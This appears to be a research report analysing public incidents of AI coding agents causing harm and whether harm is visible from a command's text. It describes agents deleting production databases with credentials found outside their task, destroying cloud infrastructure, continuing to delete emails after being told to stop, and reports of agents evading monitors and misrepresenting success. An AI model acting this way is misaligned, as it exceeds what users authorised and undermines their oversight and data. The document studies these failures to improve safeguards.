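# Are the Harmful Actions of AI Agents Obvious or Subtle? Evidence from Public Incidents

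## How coding agents act and what makes an action obvious

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools and acts on the results. A user asks in plain English for a bug fix or a tidier project, and the agent reads files, edits them, runs programs and reads the output until the model requests no more actions. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor are among the best-known products, and they have reached millions of users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that one session can involve hundreds of file operations and commands. The agent performs them on the user's own machine with the user's privileges, so it can delete anything the user could.

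Coding agents have deleted databases, exposed credentials and corrupted files. Some of these actions looked wrong before they ran, as people tend to assume when they ask why nothing stopped the agent. Others were commands that developers run many times a day, which a rule against dangerous wording would not have caught.

### One tool call, from request to effect

The language model inside an agent only produces text. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a tool call, a structured request for one action, such as running a command or editing a file. Separate software, called the harness, receives the request, runs or rejects it, and sends the result back to the model.

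*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) illustrates the cycle with a user's request to add an architecture diagram to a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The harness sends the model this request, a list of the available tools, a description of what the agent may access, and the name of the current folder. The model responds with a tool call containing the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to everything it sent before, and queries the model again. The model can now propose an edit, which the harness carries out before returning the result. The cycle ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

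To prevent harm, a check has to act after the model proposes an action and before the action takes effect. At that point the harness can run the call, refuse it or ask the user. According to Anthropic's permission guide for Claude Code, instructions in the prompt influence what the model attempts, but only the harness's own rules and settings change what the harness allows. The harness has limited information for this decision. The command in Bolin's example is thirteen characters long, and a command does not list the files, databases and accounts it will touch.

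Most of the harm comes through the shell, the program that takes typed commands and runs them. Harnesses also supply narrower built-in tools, such as one that edits a single file. Because the harness implements these tools, it can check the file path in each call. A shell command, however, can start any program on the machine, and the harness can check only the command's text, not what the program will do once it is running.

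Two features of ordinary software work make a command's wording a poor guide to what it will do. First, the passwords, tokens and keys that let a program into a database or cloud account, known as credentials, are commonly kept in files or in settings that the shell passes to every program it starts. A command can therefore use a powerful credential without naming it. Second, developers keep test copies separate from production, the live system and data that customers use. A staging copy, for example, imitates production for a last trial before release. Production and staging may run the same software and contain tables with the same names. The only difference may be one address in a settings file, so the wording of a command may not show which of them it will reach.

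Before running a command that needs approval, the harness pauses, shows the command to the user and waits for a yes or a no. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts, and describes people who stop paying close attention after approving many of them. The figure alone doesn't prove inattention, since most proposals may deserve a yes. Even attentive users can miss a harmful action, because the prompt shows the command but not its effects. A user who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, authorises whatever code that script contains. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found uninformative approvals among the causes in 31 of them. Current versions of Claude Code no longer rely on prompts by default. Interactive sessions start in auto mode, where a second model reviews many of the actions that a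 person would otherwise have had to approve.

### Two questions inside "obvious"

Two people can disagree about whether a harmful command was obvious and both be right, because they mean different things by "obvious". One means that the text names a risky operation, such as deleting, overwriting or publishing something. The other means that the text shows the operation to be harmful on this machine, with this data, for this user. The command `rm -rf output` is obvious in the first sense, since it deletes a folder called "output" and everything in it, but a reader can't tell from the text whether deleting that folder is harmful.

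In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that the harm of an action depends on what the user authorized, whereas harmful content such as disinformation is equally harmful whoever requested it. An action oversteps when it exercises any authority that the user did not grant. Their example is the call `delete_user(7731)`, which is routine if an administrator wants that account closed. In their scenario, the instruction instead comes from material that the agent retrieved, where it is presented as part of a quality test, and the user never authorized the deletion. Because the call is identical in both cases, Li and Zhao conclude that whether an action is harmful cannot be determined from the model's output alone.

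In general, a command string alone doesn't seem to show whether the user authorised the action. In practice, though, some commands are so unlikely to be authorised that the string is nearly enough to decide, because hardly anybody authorises an agent to erase their home directory. A check can also read the user's messages, which often state part of what the user authorised. But an authorised action can still cause harm. If a user tells an agent to reset the database and it does, the company can still lose its records because both were wrong about which database the settings pointed to.

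Taken together, the two questions yield three levels. They are this reference's own coding scheme and come from none of the works it cites.

- A self-evident action is one whose text alone shows that it would be harmful in almost any setting.
- A context-dependent action is one whose text names a risky operation, but whose harm depends on the target, the destination or the user's consent.
- An ordinary-looking action is one whose text names no risky operation at all.

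A level describes the text of an action, not how careful the agent was. A command can still count as ordinary-looking even if the agent had just read the settings file that made it harmful and so could have known better. Because the scheme sorts a selected sample of public incidents, it also can't measure how often agents cause harm.

### One example at each level

The command `rm -rf ~` deletes the user's home directory, where documents, settings and keys are stored. The program `rm` removes files, `-rf` makes it delete folders and their contents without confirmation, and the tilde stands for the home directory. To recognise the command as harmful, a check needs only its text and how the shell expands the tilde. The agent's aim makes no difference. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent was trying to delete a stray file named "~", failed to mark the character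 as literal, and erased the home directory. The word "almost" in the definition allows for disposable machines, where the home directory may contain nothing that anybody wants. By default, Claude Code treats the home directory as a critical path, so no allow rule can approve a command that it recognises as removing the directory. Even in the mode that skips permission prompts, it still shows a prompt for such a command. The user can turn that prompt off too, through a setting that Anthropic recommends only for isolated environments with nothing in them worth keeping.

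Whether `rm -rf output` is harmful depends partly on what the folder contains. If it is a build folder, it holds files that a program generated from the source code and can regenerate in a minute, so deleting it is routine. But it might hold the only copy of a month's measurements. Checking the command means finding out whether the contents exist anywhere else and whether the user wanted this folder deleted. A request to "clean up the project" may or may not cover it.

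Version control can answer part of this. Git, the standard tool for recording the history of a project's files, can list work that nobody has yet saved to that history. In auto mode, Claude Code runs `git status` before a deletion of this kind to show the reviewing model whether such work is present. But Git leaves out files that the user has told it to ignore, which Zhong and colleagues note are often the sensitive and large ones. Build folders are usually ignored too, so Git may list nothing for the folder in doubt, whether or not it contains unsaved work.

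The last command is `npm test`, which runs a project's test suite, the programs that check whether its code behaves as it should. According to the manual of npm, a widely used tool for JavaScript projects, the command runs whatever the project's package file defines under the name "test", so the command's text doesn't even show which program will run. Test suites that use a database often begin by emptying it, to start from a known state. This is normally harmless because the tests have their own database. For example, Django, a framework for building websites, creates separate, blank databases for tests and leaves the production one alone (*Writing and running tests*, Django documentation). But if a project's settings point the tests at the production database, emptying it deletes customers' records.

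*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment based on a report of a deleted production database. The experiment compared two copies of a project that differed only in whether the tests shared the production database or used a temporary one. Agents running on current models wiped the production rows in about half of the sessions with the shared database. The rows survived in all 15 control sessions, which used the temporary database. The shared database is the hazard, meaning the feature of the environment that makes an action harmful, and an instruction to run the tests doesn't mention it.

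To catch this, a check must determine which database the tests will open. It could read the package file, the test configuration and the settings passed on by the shell, or it could monitor the connection itself. Harness developers have good reason to do neither for a command this common. Anthropic's permission guide uses `npm test` in its sample approval prompt, which includes an option to stop asking. Choosing that option saves a rule for future sessions in the same project. In auto mode, a narrow rule that allows `npm test` remains active and approves the command before it reaches the second model. The old approval still applies if somebody later points the tests at a different database.

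### How to score a check

A check can fail by blocking harmless work or by letting harm through, and a record of its decisions has four cells.

| | The action is harmful | The action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The check blocks it | Correct block | False positive |
| The check lets it through | False negative | Correct pass |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions (the right-hand column) that a check blocks, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful actions (the left-hand column) that it lets through. Neither rate depends on how common harmful actions are, but the experience of using the check does. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and ten of them are harmful. A check with a false positive rate of 1% and a false negative rate of 20% will block about 100 harmless actions and eight harmful ones, and let two harmful ones through.

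The test-suite example shows the limits of judging a command by its text alone. If `npm test` resets a temporary database in 100 projects and the live one in another 100, a check using only the command's text can't distinguish the two groups. Always blocking the command gives a false negative rate of zero and a false positive rate of 100%, always allowing it reverses those figures, and blocking at random half the time gives about 50% for each. The two rates add up to 100% under any policy, which is no better than guessing, and a more sophisticated pattern can't change that because the text is identical in every case. For `rm -rf ~`, the text is nearly sufficient, and both rates can come close to zero. For `rm -rf output`, the text shows that the command deletes something but not whether the deletion is harmful.

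Checks on an agent's actions differ mainly in where they get their information. A text filter is a fixed rule that allows, blocks or escalates an action by matching its wording against patterns. A semantic monitor is a model that judges what an action would do and whether the user authorised it. A check on effects and permissions controls what a program can reach or what happens to its changes, regardless of the action's wording. For example, it can keep the production password away from the agent or hold file changes until the user has reviewed them.

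How well each of them works also depends on where the harm comes from. Anthropic's account of auto mode lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager and take steps the user would not have approved, or it may make an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. It may fall for a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted in material the agent reads in order to redirect it. Or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. This report is mostly about unintended harm from the first two. Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that they examined, though their collection contains only incidents that people chose to report. An attacker can choose wording that gets past a filter, but an agent that has mistaken production for a test copy runs the same command it would have run on the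 test copy, without disguising it.

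## What the public record of incidents counts

The 72 incidents of real-world harm come from ROGUE-AI, a catalogue that Wang and colleagues published in November 2026 as the basis for their experiments. Two similar collections date from the same autumn. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes 487 records of events involving AI agents, and Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of agents misusing files. The three teams had different aims, and none set out to learn whether an action's text revealed the harm. Their figures still bear on that question, but interpreting them requires knowing what each team counted.

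### Three ways to collect incidents

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to search the web in six rounds. In the first round, eight agents each worked from a written brief on one area of agent use. In the later rounds, the agents ran fixed queries that other researchers can repeat. An event qualified if an agent took an action through a tool and the action caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. This definition includes attacks that researchers demonstrated on shipped products, but not attacks on research prototypes.

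The search produced 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Another agent compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as the company's own account or a security advisory, and corrected 76 records. The team then excluded unconfirmed records, incidents not caused by an agent's choice, and incidents they could reproduce only by training a model. That left 199 eligible incidents.

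Two language models from different vendors labelled each incident separately, and a third resolved any differences. One of the researchers checked 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the attacker and root cause labels in all of them. The root cause labels are less certain than this check suggests. When a model relabelled the 72 incidents of real-world harm without seeing the existing labels, its labels matched on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases and on the root cause in only 55.

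The registry is broader. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, legal records and the press. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records that cover 2022 to early September 2026. Every record needs a source that the team could open and a supporting verbatim quotation. A record may describe a single event, a whole attack campaign, or a software flaw that nobody has exploited, so a campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as the loss of one user's folder. The registry also includes self-driving machines, attacks on AI systems, and cases where a person acted on a model's output. One person assigned the labels and a second reviewed them with the labels in view, so nobody knows how often two people labeling independently would agree.

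Zhong and colleagues counted reports about files on a user's own machine. Of their 290 reports, 205 come from GitHub, where many software projects keep their code and lists of known problems. The others come from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The team left out duplicates and any report in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its output. They classed only 158 reports, a little over half, as incidents with confirmed harm. They classed another 49 as exploits, in which somebody demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses, which are flaws with no demonstrated impact.

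The collections also overlap. Both ROGUE-AI and the registry include the July 2025 incident in which an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted a production database, so adding the totals would count some events twice.

### Demonstrated attacks and actual harm

ROGUE-AI's 199 eligible incidents consist of 72 incidents of harm in the wild, 89 attacks that researchers demonstrated, 28 incidents from vendors' own evaluations and 10 attack campaigns described in threat reports. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 demonstrated attacks, and most often led the agent to disclose data. It accounted for only 2 of the 72 incidents in the wild, 62 of which had no attacker. The most common harm in the wild was data loss, with 32 incidents, followed by disclosed data and escapes from a confined environment, with 10 each. Wang and colleagues label the two most common causes "wrong target",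 with 23 incidents, and "unchecked authority", with 21.

Part of this contrast comes from who reported the incidents. Security researchers choose what to demonstrate, and an attack that works repeatedly on a well-known product makes a good demonstration, so the figure of 76 in 89 describes what they test. Reports of accidents, such as unintended deletions, mostly come from the people affected. The figure of 2 in 72 doesn't show that prompt injection rarely succeeds, because a victim may never discover that an injected instruction caused an agent to send a password to a stranger.

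The registry shows the same divide. Kumar and colleagues record harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence, so a successful proof of concept on a live product doesn't count. They also sort records by how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Records | With realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack observed in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure, with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
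| Responsible disclosure of a flaw or threat | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The registry's 199 responsible disclosures and ROGUE-AI's 199 eligible incidents match only by coincidence. In one of the two disclosures with realised harm, the Copilot assistant returned private code and working credentials from a cache. In the other, somebody used an exposed token to publish an unauthorised version of a software package. Across the whole registry, 38% of records involve realised harm, but Kumar and colleagues warn that this share reflects the mix of sources, not the risk of using an agent. If researchers disclosed another 200 flaws, the share would fall even if using an agent were just as risky as before.

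Many of the 87 safety failures with realised harm have nothing to do with coding agents. Subtracting the registry's published subtotals shows that 44 of the 92 safety failures involve physical machines that don't run on generative models. Counting only generative systems that took the action themselves leaves 38 safety failures, 34 of them with realised harm.

In that subset, 44 attacks in the wild caused realised harm. Attacks therefore outnumber accidents among the registry's harmful events, whereas in ROGUE-AI accidents outnumber attacks by 62 to 10. The inclusion rules probably explain most of the difference. Wang and colleagues excluded agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and grouped campaigns from threat reports separately, while the registry includes misuse and attack campaigns. The claim that most harm from agents has no attacker is therefore true only if the count excludes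 people who use agents to attack others. ROGUE-AI supports the narrower claim that, in public reports of agents harming somebody while working for a well-meaning owner, there is usually no attacker.

### What the labels reveal about obviousness

The label "wrong target" seems at first to settle whether the harm was visible. If an agent deleted the wrong database, the same command aimed at the right one might have been harmless, which would make the action context-dependent. But the label describes the mistake and not the command. Wang and colleagues' annotation guide applies it to any action on the wrong environment, database, path, recipient, account, amount or unit, and actions at all three levels of obviousness can fit that definition:

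- The agent that tried to delete a stray file named "~" and erased a home directory acted on the wrong path, though `rm -rf ~` is self-evident.
- In an incident at DataTalks.Club, which does have this label in ROGUE-AI, Claude Code ran `terraform destroy` and removed the production systems. The command takes down cloud infrastructure, and its text names a destructive operation without showing whether the systems are disposable. It is context-dependent.
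- A test suite that empties the production database acts on the wrong database, though `npm test` is ordinary-looking.

"Unchecked authority" is even harder to classify as obvious or subtle. The labelling models could use it only when no other cause fitted and the agent did roughly what the user asked but took a high-impact step that a human process would have held back for confirmation. For example, coding agents pushed internal screenshots to public repositories under employees' accounts. Harm under this label seems to depend on consent or an organisation's rules, which a command doesn't show. But a step can also be high-impact because it is drastic, and that may be obvious from the command's text.

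Another 7 of the 72 incidents are labelled "instruction disregard", which means that the agent broke an explicit rule from its user, such as a code freeze (a period when nobody may change the live system). A check would need to see the conversation to know about the rule, but it might recognise the command as harmful without knowing the rule. The labels don't show that these 7 actions and the earlier 23 and 21, 51 of the 72 in total, were subtle, because each label could apply to an obviously harmful command.

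Zhong and colleagues label effects on files, and report that 44% of the 207 incidents and exploits involved writes, 39% deletions and 17% leaks of secrets. The writes include cases where agents overwrote source code with placeholder stubs, cut files to zero bytes or replaced real content with generated data. Coding agents spend most of their time saving files, so many of these harmful writes probably looked ordinary, and a rule that checks only for deletions would not stop them. But the label "write" also covers more obvious actions, such as emptying a file with a shell command that plainly does so.

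The scope of the harm is the only label that a reader could sometimes check against a command. The harm reached outside the project folder in 42% of cases: 15% to system files, 14% to the user's other files and 13% to secrets. In these cases, the command often contains a path outside the project, which a check can look for. Such a path is a weak signal, though, because package managers normally write to shared folders and programs normally read settings from the home directory. In the other 58% of cases, the harm stayed inside the folder where the agent was supposed to be working.

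Whether a loss was permanent depends almost entirely on the environment, because the same deletion could be easy or impossible to reverse depending on whether somebody had made a copy. Where the outcome is known, 40% of cases involved permanent loss, which was total in 23% and partial in 17%. In another 31% the user could recover easily, for example by restoring a saved version from Git, and in the remaining 29% recovery took substantial effort.

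A fourth collection shows how much the counts depend on definitions. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures by hand from an initial set of 16,586 GitHub issues. They labeled 134 of the failures "destructive operations", 44 "secrets leakage" and only 10 "data corruption". Zhong and colleagues also drew mostly on GitHub but found more harmful writes than deletions.

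The two results conflict less than they seem to. Al Hasan and Biswas define a destructive operation as the execution of irreversible commands that permanently delete data or code without authorisation. They give the example of an agent that removed 3,421 lines of working code and replaced them with code that did not work. Zhong and colleagues would probably count that as a write. Al Hasan and Biswas's label combines what the command does, what was lost and whether the user consented, which a measure of obviousness has to keep separate.

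None of the four collections labels incidents by the wording of the command, and no other public dataset appears to either. The closest is a Squidbrake benchmark that, according to Wang and colleagues, reruns the commands from 12 real incidents against Squidbrake's own rules. Such commands are the right material for judging a text filter, but 12 incidents are few, and they are probably unusual, since a report is more likely to preserve a short command with a spectacular result than a long script.

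The cataloguers often had no command to label. According to Wang and colleagues, reports seldom include the conversation or tool output that came before the harmful action. Al Hasan and Biswas found that users often leave out their exact prompts, for privacy or because the project is confidential. The website of Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* lists "whether a safeguard held" as a fact coded for every record, but Kumar and colleagues report that their sources lack this information for 390 of the 487 records. They list the access that an agent's tools had as "unknown" for all 487.

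Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) warned in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that existing reporting processes were not sufficient for understanding agent incidents. They gave user prompts as an example of information that would help. Without the prompt, a cataloguer often can't tell whether the user authorised an action that is harmful only in some contexts.

### Harm that never reaches a catalogue

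Users, researchers and journalists decide which events become public, and they don't choose at random. A developer who loses a home directory notices immediately and has a clear incident to report. If an agent instead replaces a column of measurements with invented ones, the developer may not find out for months, or may never find out and so never report it. Most users in the filesystem study noticed the harm at once, as one would expect of people who reported it.

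A made-up example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose agents take 1,000 harmful actions, of which 200 are openly destructive and 800 look ordinary. If people report half of the openly destructive ones but only 5% of the ordinary-looking ones, a catalogue will contain 100 openly destructive actions and 40 that look ordinary. A reader would conclude that 71% of harmful actions are openly destructive, when the true share is 20%.

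Another bias works in the opposite direction, because harnesses block or flag some of the most blatant commands. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that hold. If a harness blocks an agent's attempt to run `rm -rf ~`, the attempt usually goes unreported. A catalogue therefore contains mainly actions that passed existing checks or ran without any, which makes harm look subtler than the full range of what agents attempt. Nobody has measured either bias, so it isn't clear which is larger.

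The catalogues also reflect who publishes reports. Claude Code accounts for 97 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, and Anthropic and OpenAI products account for 53 and 50 of ROGUE-AI's 199 incidents. Wang and colleagues suspect that such counts follow the size and openness of each vendor's user base, and both companies' totals include incidents from their own evaluations. In the registry, the largest source is one independent research site. Among records in which a generative system took the action itself, removing that site's records raises the share with realised harm from 24% to 31%, and removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. The registry's compilers also disclose an interest of their own, since their employer sells security products for agents.

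Cataloguers sometimes choose incidents by their own judgement. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 18 incidents from tests of AI models. METR says these were the most interesting ones from a quick review, in a body of tests where it had found more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. This is a reasonable way to pick instructive cases, but it means the collection can't be used to estimate how common such cases are.

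The rise in incidents is equally hard to interpret. ROGUE-AI contains 63 eligible incidents from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026, and the number without an attacker rose from 13 to 77. Agents may have become more dangerous, but more people may also have been using them or writing about what went wrong.

The most serious gap for judging checks is that the catalogues don't count harmless runs, so nobody can work out a check's false positive rate from them. A rule that blocked every `terraform destroy` would look faultless against a list of incidents, because the list leaves out the times engineers used the command safely to take down test systems they had finished with. A catalogue with good records of the commands could help estimate how many reported incidents a filter would have missed, but not how much ordinary work the filter would stop.

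A list of incidents can't show how often agents misbehave, but researchers can calculate a rate if they start from sessions instead of complaints. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of agents evading a monitor in around 2% of real coding sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in another 2% or so. These figures cover dishonest conduct, so they don't measure how often agents delete databases.

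### The Swedish television deletion

Some reported incidents may not involve an agent. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had "let an AI agent into the server", and that the agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show. There was no working backup of the edit, so the broadcaster, TV4, postponed the season until 2027 while editors cut it again from the raw footage. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 investigated and concluded that human error had caused the deletion, with no AI involved.

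The doubts were public almost from the start. On 14 October, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) posed the claim as a question. The next day, the headline of *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, on Tom's Hardware, also said that the agent had "wiped the finished season", although the article included TV4's finding that the cause was "the human factor". *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) retold the AI version as fact beneath a subheading that gave TV4's explanation. It introduced the story as a repeat of a case earlier in the year in which an agent had destroyed a company's data, and by then readers had heard enough of these stories to find another one plausible.

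Little public evidence supports either account. Aftonbladet attributed its version to sources, and TV4, which had commissioned the show, did the investigation itself. None of these articles includes a log or command showing what ran on the server. Still, the only investigation with a published result found no agent, so the case doesn't belong in a count of harm by agents.

Wang and colleagues' checks found that the television deletion was one of two records, out of 253, that conflicted with their sources. A cataloguer who relied on the headlines would have entered it as data loss without an attacker. That entry would have looked typical, because data loss is the most common harm in ROGUE-AI and most of the harmful incidents there have no attacker. News coverage is the only source for 29 of the 199 eligible incidents, so Wang and colleagues had no first-hand account to check those stories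 against.

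## Deletions that the command states openly

Nobody has published a command or a log for the Swedish television deletion. Five other well-known incidents are better documented, because in each the owner or vendor has confirmed that something went wrong and described it. People often have cases like these in mind when they call an agent's mistake blatant. The deletion is usually obvious from the command's wording, but finding out whether the harm was also obvious takes more investigation.

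### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database with one request, which took nine seconds. The founder, Jer Crane, published a long account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine job in the staging environment. It ran into a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage where a database keeps its files. The volume was at Railway, a hosting company. Railway accepts such requests through an API, an interface for programs, from anyone who supplies a valid token. The agent searched for a token, found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task, and used the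 general-purpose program `curl` to send Railway a request with this instruction inside:

`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

A reader who has never heard of Railway can see that this deletes a volume. The facts that turned it into a disaster are missing from the text:

- The volume was live. Its identifier is a string of letters and digits that gives no hint of the environment.
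- According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they went with it.
- PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane did not know that it could also delete storage.
- Deleting the same volume from Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it. Through the API, the deletion ran at once.

When Crane asked the agent why, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model generates such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the call, though it is consistent with the task being in staging. The agent also listed the safety rules it said it had broken, which Crane treats as a confession. Of the two rules it quoted, one forbids guessing, which the agent said it had done, and the other bans destructive *git* commands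 unless the user asks for them. Read literally, the second rule did not cover a request to a hosting company.

Crane restored a backup that was three months old. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still had not told him whether it could recover the data.

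Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the company recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. Retellings that rely on Crane's first post therefore overstate the final loss, though not the chaos of that weekend.

The two accounts also disagree about how Railway worked. Crane wrote that Railway tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including tokens tied to one project and one environment, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to create, and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required. Abdelwahab also says that Railway keeps a separate set of offsite backups for disasters, and that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway has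 since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay as deletions made in the dashboard.

The call is context-dependent because the command did not show which environment the volume served. A check could have caught it by looking that up in Railway's systems, or by reviewing the conversation, in which nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

### DataTalks.Club

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. On the evening of 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move another project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. His *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (2026) gives a timeline of what followed.

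He runs his systems with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists the existing resources it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` removes everything in that list.

To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform setup as the course platform. Claude advised him to keep them apart. He had just changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform planned to build everything from scratch, and the agent had already started creating duplicates of existing systems when he stopped it. He explained in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, that the agent was running with permission prompts switched off. After stopping it, he told it to leave production alone, delete only the new resources and show him the list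 first.

While the agent removed duplicates one by one, Grigorev copied an archive containing the old state file to the new laptop and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, where the old state file replaced the new one without Grigorev noticing. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which it described as "cleaner and simpler" than deleting resources individually.

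Before the swap, that command would have removed the duplicates, as intended. After it, the command removed the course platform's database, network, load balancers and servers, along with two and a half years of students' homework and projects. It also deleted the automatic backups. AWS had a copy that customers can't see and restored it 24 hours later, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev had upgraded his support plan to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his bill.

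Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop. In Grigorev's account, that mistake caused the duplicates, but the command could reach production because of the old state file. His two accounts differ slightly on whether he agreed to the agent's actions. In the first he did not stop the agent, while in the interview he thought its suggestion made sense and went along with it. He takes the blame in both. After the incident he stopped letting agents execute Terraform commands and began reviewing every plan himself.

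This action is also context-dependent, because what it destroyed depended on which resources were in the state file when the command ran. Terraform can list those resources. By default it also shows what it is about to destroy and waits for a typed "yes", but Grigorev's timeline mentions an "auto-approve" command, which skips that wait.

### The AWS outage and Kiro

The third incident is the hardest to classify because Amazon has not published the action involved. In December 2025, an interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter and said the interruption lasted 13 hours.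 GeekWire compared that report with Amazon's response and reported that the affected region was in mainland China.

Amazon responded with an unusually sharp public statement, blaming user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on). It argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption and announced new safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that the agent reportedly had an operator's permissions and that peer review had not been mandatory before.

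These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. An overly broad role explains why a deletion could succeed, but not why anyone, human or agent, attempted one. Amazon did not address in its statement whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. The clearest factual dispute is over a second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

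Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, describes the action as a "teardown-and-replace" in CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform. Amazon has not confirmed this. If the description is right, the request might not have used the word "delete". When an engineer asks CloudFormation to update a system, it makes some changes by building a replacement and removing the original.

Based on the Financial Times's description, the action is context-dependent, because teams routinely delete and recreate test environments. This coding is provisional and could change to ordinary-looking if the command is published. In either case, a check would have needed information showing that customers were using the environment.

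### The OpenClaw inbox

Agents used for tasks other than coding also delete things. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people connect to their email and other services. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected it to her main inbox in February 2026, after it had behaved well for weeks on a small test inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026).

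Yue's real inbox was much larger, which mattered because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a session exceeds that limit, the harness compacts it by replacing older messages with a summary. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that the instruction to wait was lost in this step. The agent started deleting emails. She told it to stop from her phone, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer hosting it to end the process.

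Accounts of the loss differ. *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (TechBriefly and Çıtak, 2026) reports that more than 200 emails were lost, whereas the AI Incident Database describes an attempt to delete. Yue herself wrote that the agent was "speedrun deleting" her inbox, which supports the claim that emails were deleted but doesn't give a number. When someone asked her online whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made a rookie mistake, she admitted the mistake, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

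Many people want such an assistant to delete old email, so whether the deletion was harmful depended on context, in this case on whether Yue had consented. A check would have needed her original instruction from somewhere other than the compacted session, because a monitor reading the same summary as the agent would also have missed it. A confirmation setting enforced by the harness would have survived the compaction, but Yue had put her condition in a prompt.

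### Home directories and drives

In July 2026 the AI investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. He was using OpenAI's Codex with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, in a mode that gives the agent a great deal of autonomy. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent working under the first got the value of `$HOME` wrong during a cleanup and ran `rm -rf /Users/mattsdevbox`. It had erased most of his home directory by the time Shumer stopped it.

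The shell variable `$HOME` holds the location of the user's home directory. Developers sometimes point it at a temporary folder so that a program under test doesn't change their real settings, and delete that folder afterwards. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said in a statement reproduced by Simon Willison (2026) that the deletions usually happen when the model tries to redefine `$HOME` as a temporary directory, makes "an honest mistake" and deletes the real home directory instead. He added that most of the handful of cases OpenAI had investigated involved full access, with no sandbox (a confined area that limits what a program can touch) and no automatic review. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026) reports that by August OpenAI had changed Codex to verify the target before a deletion.

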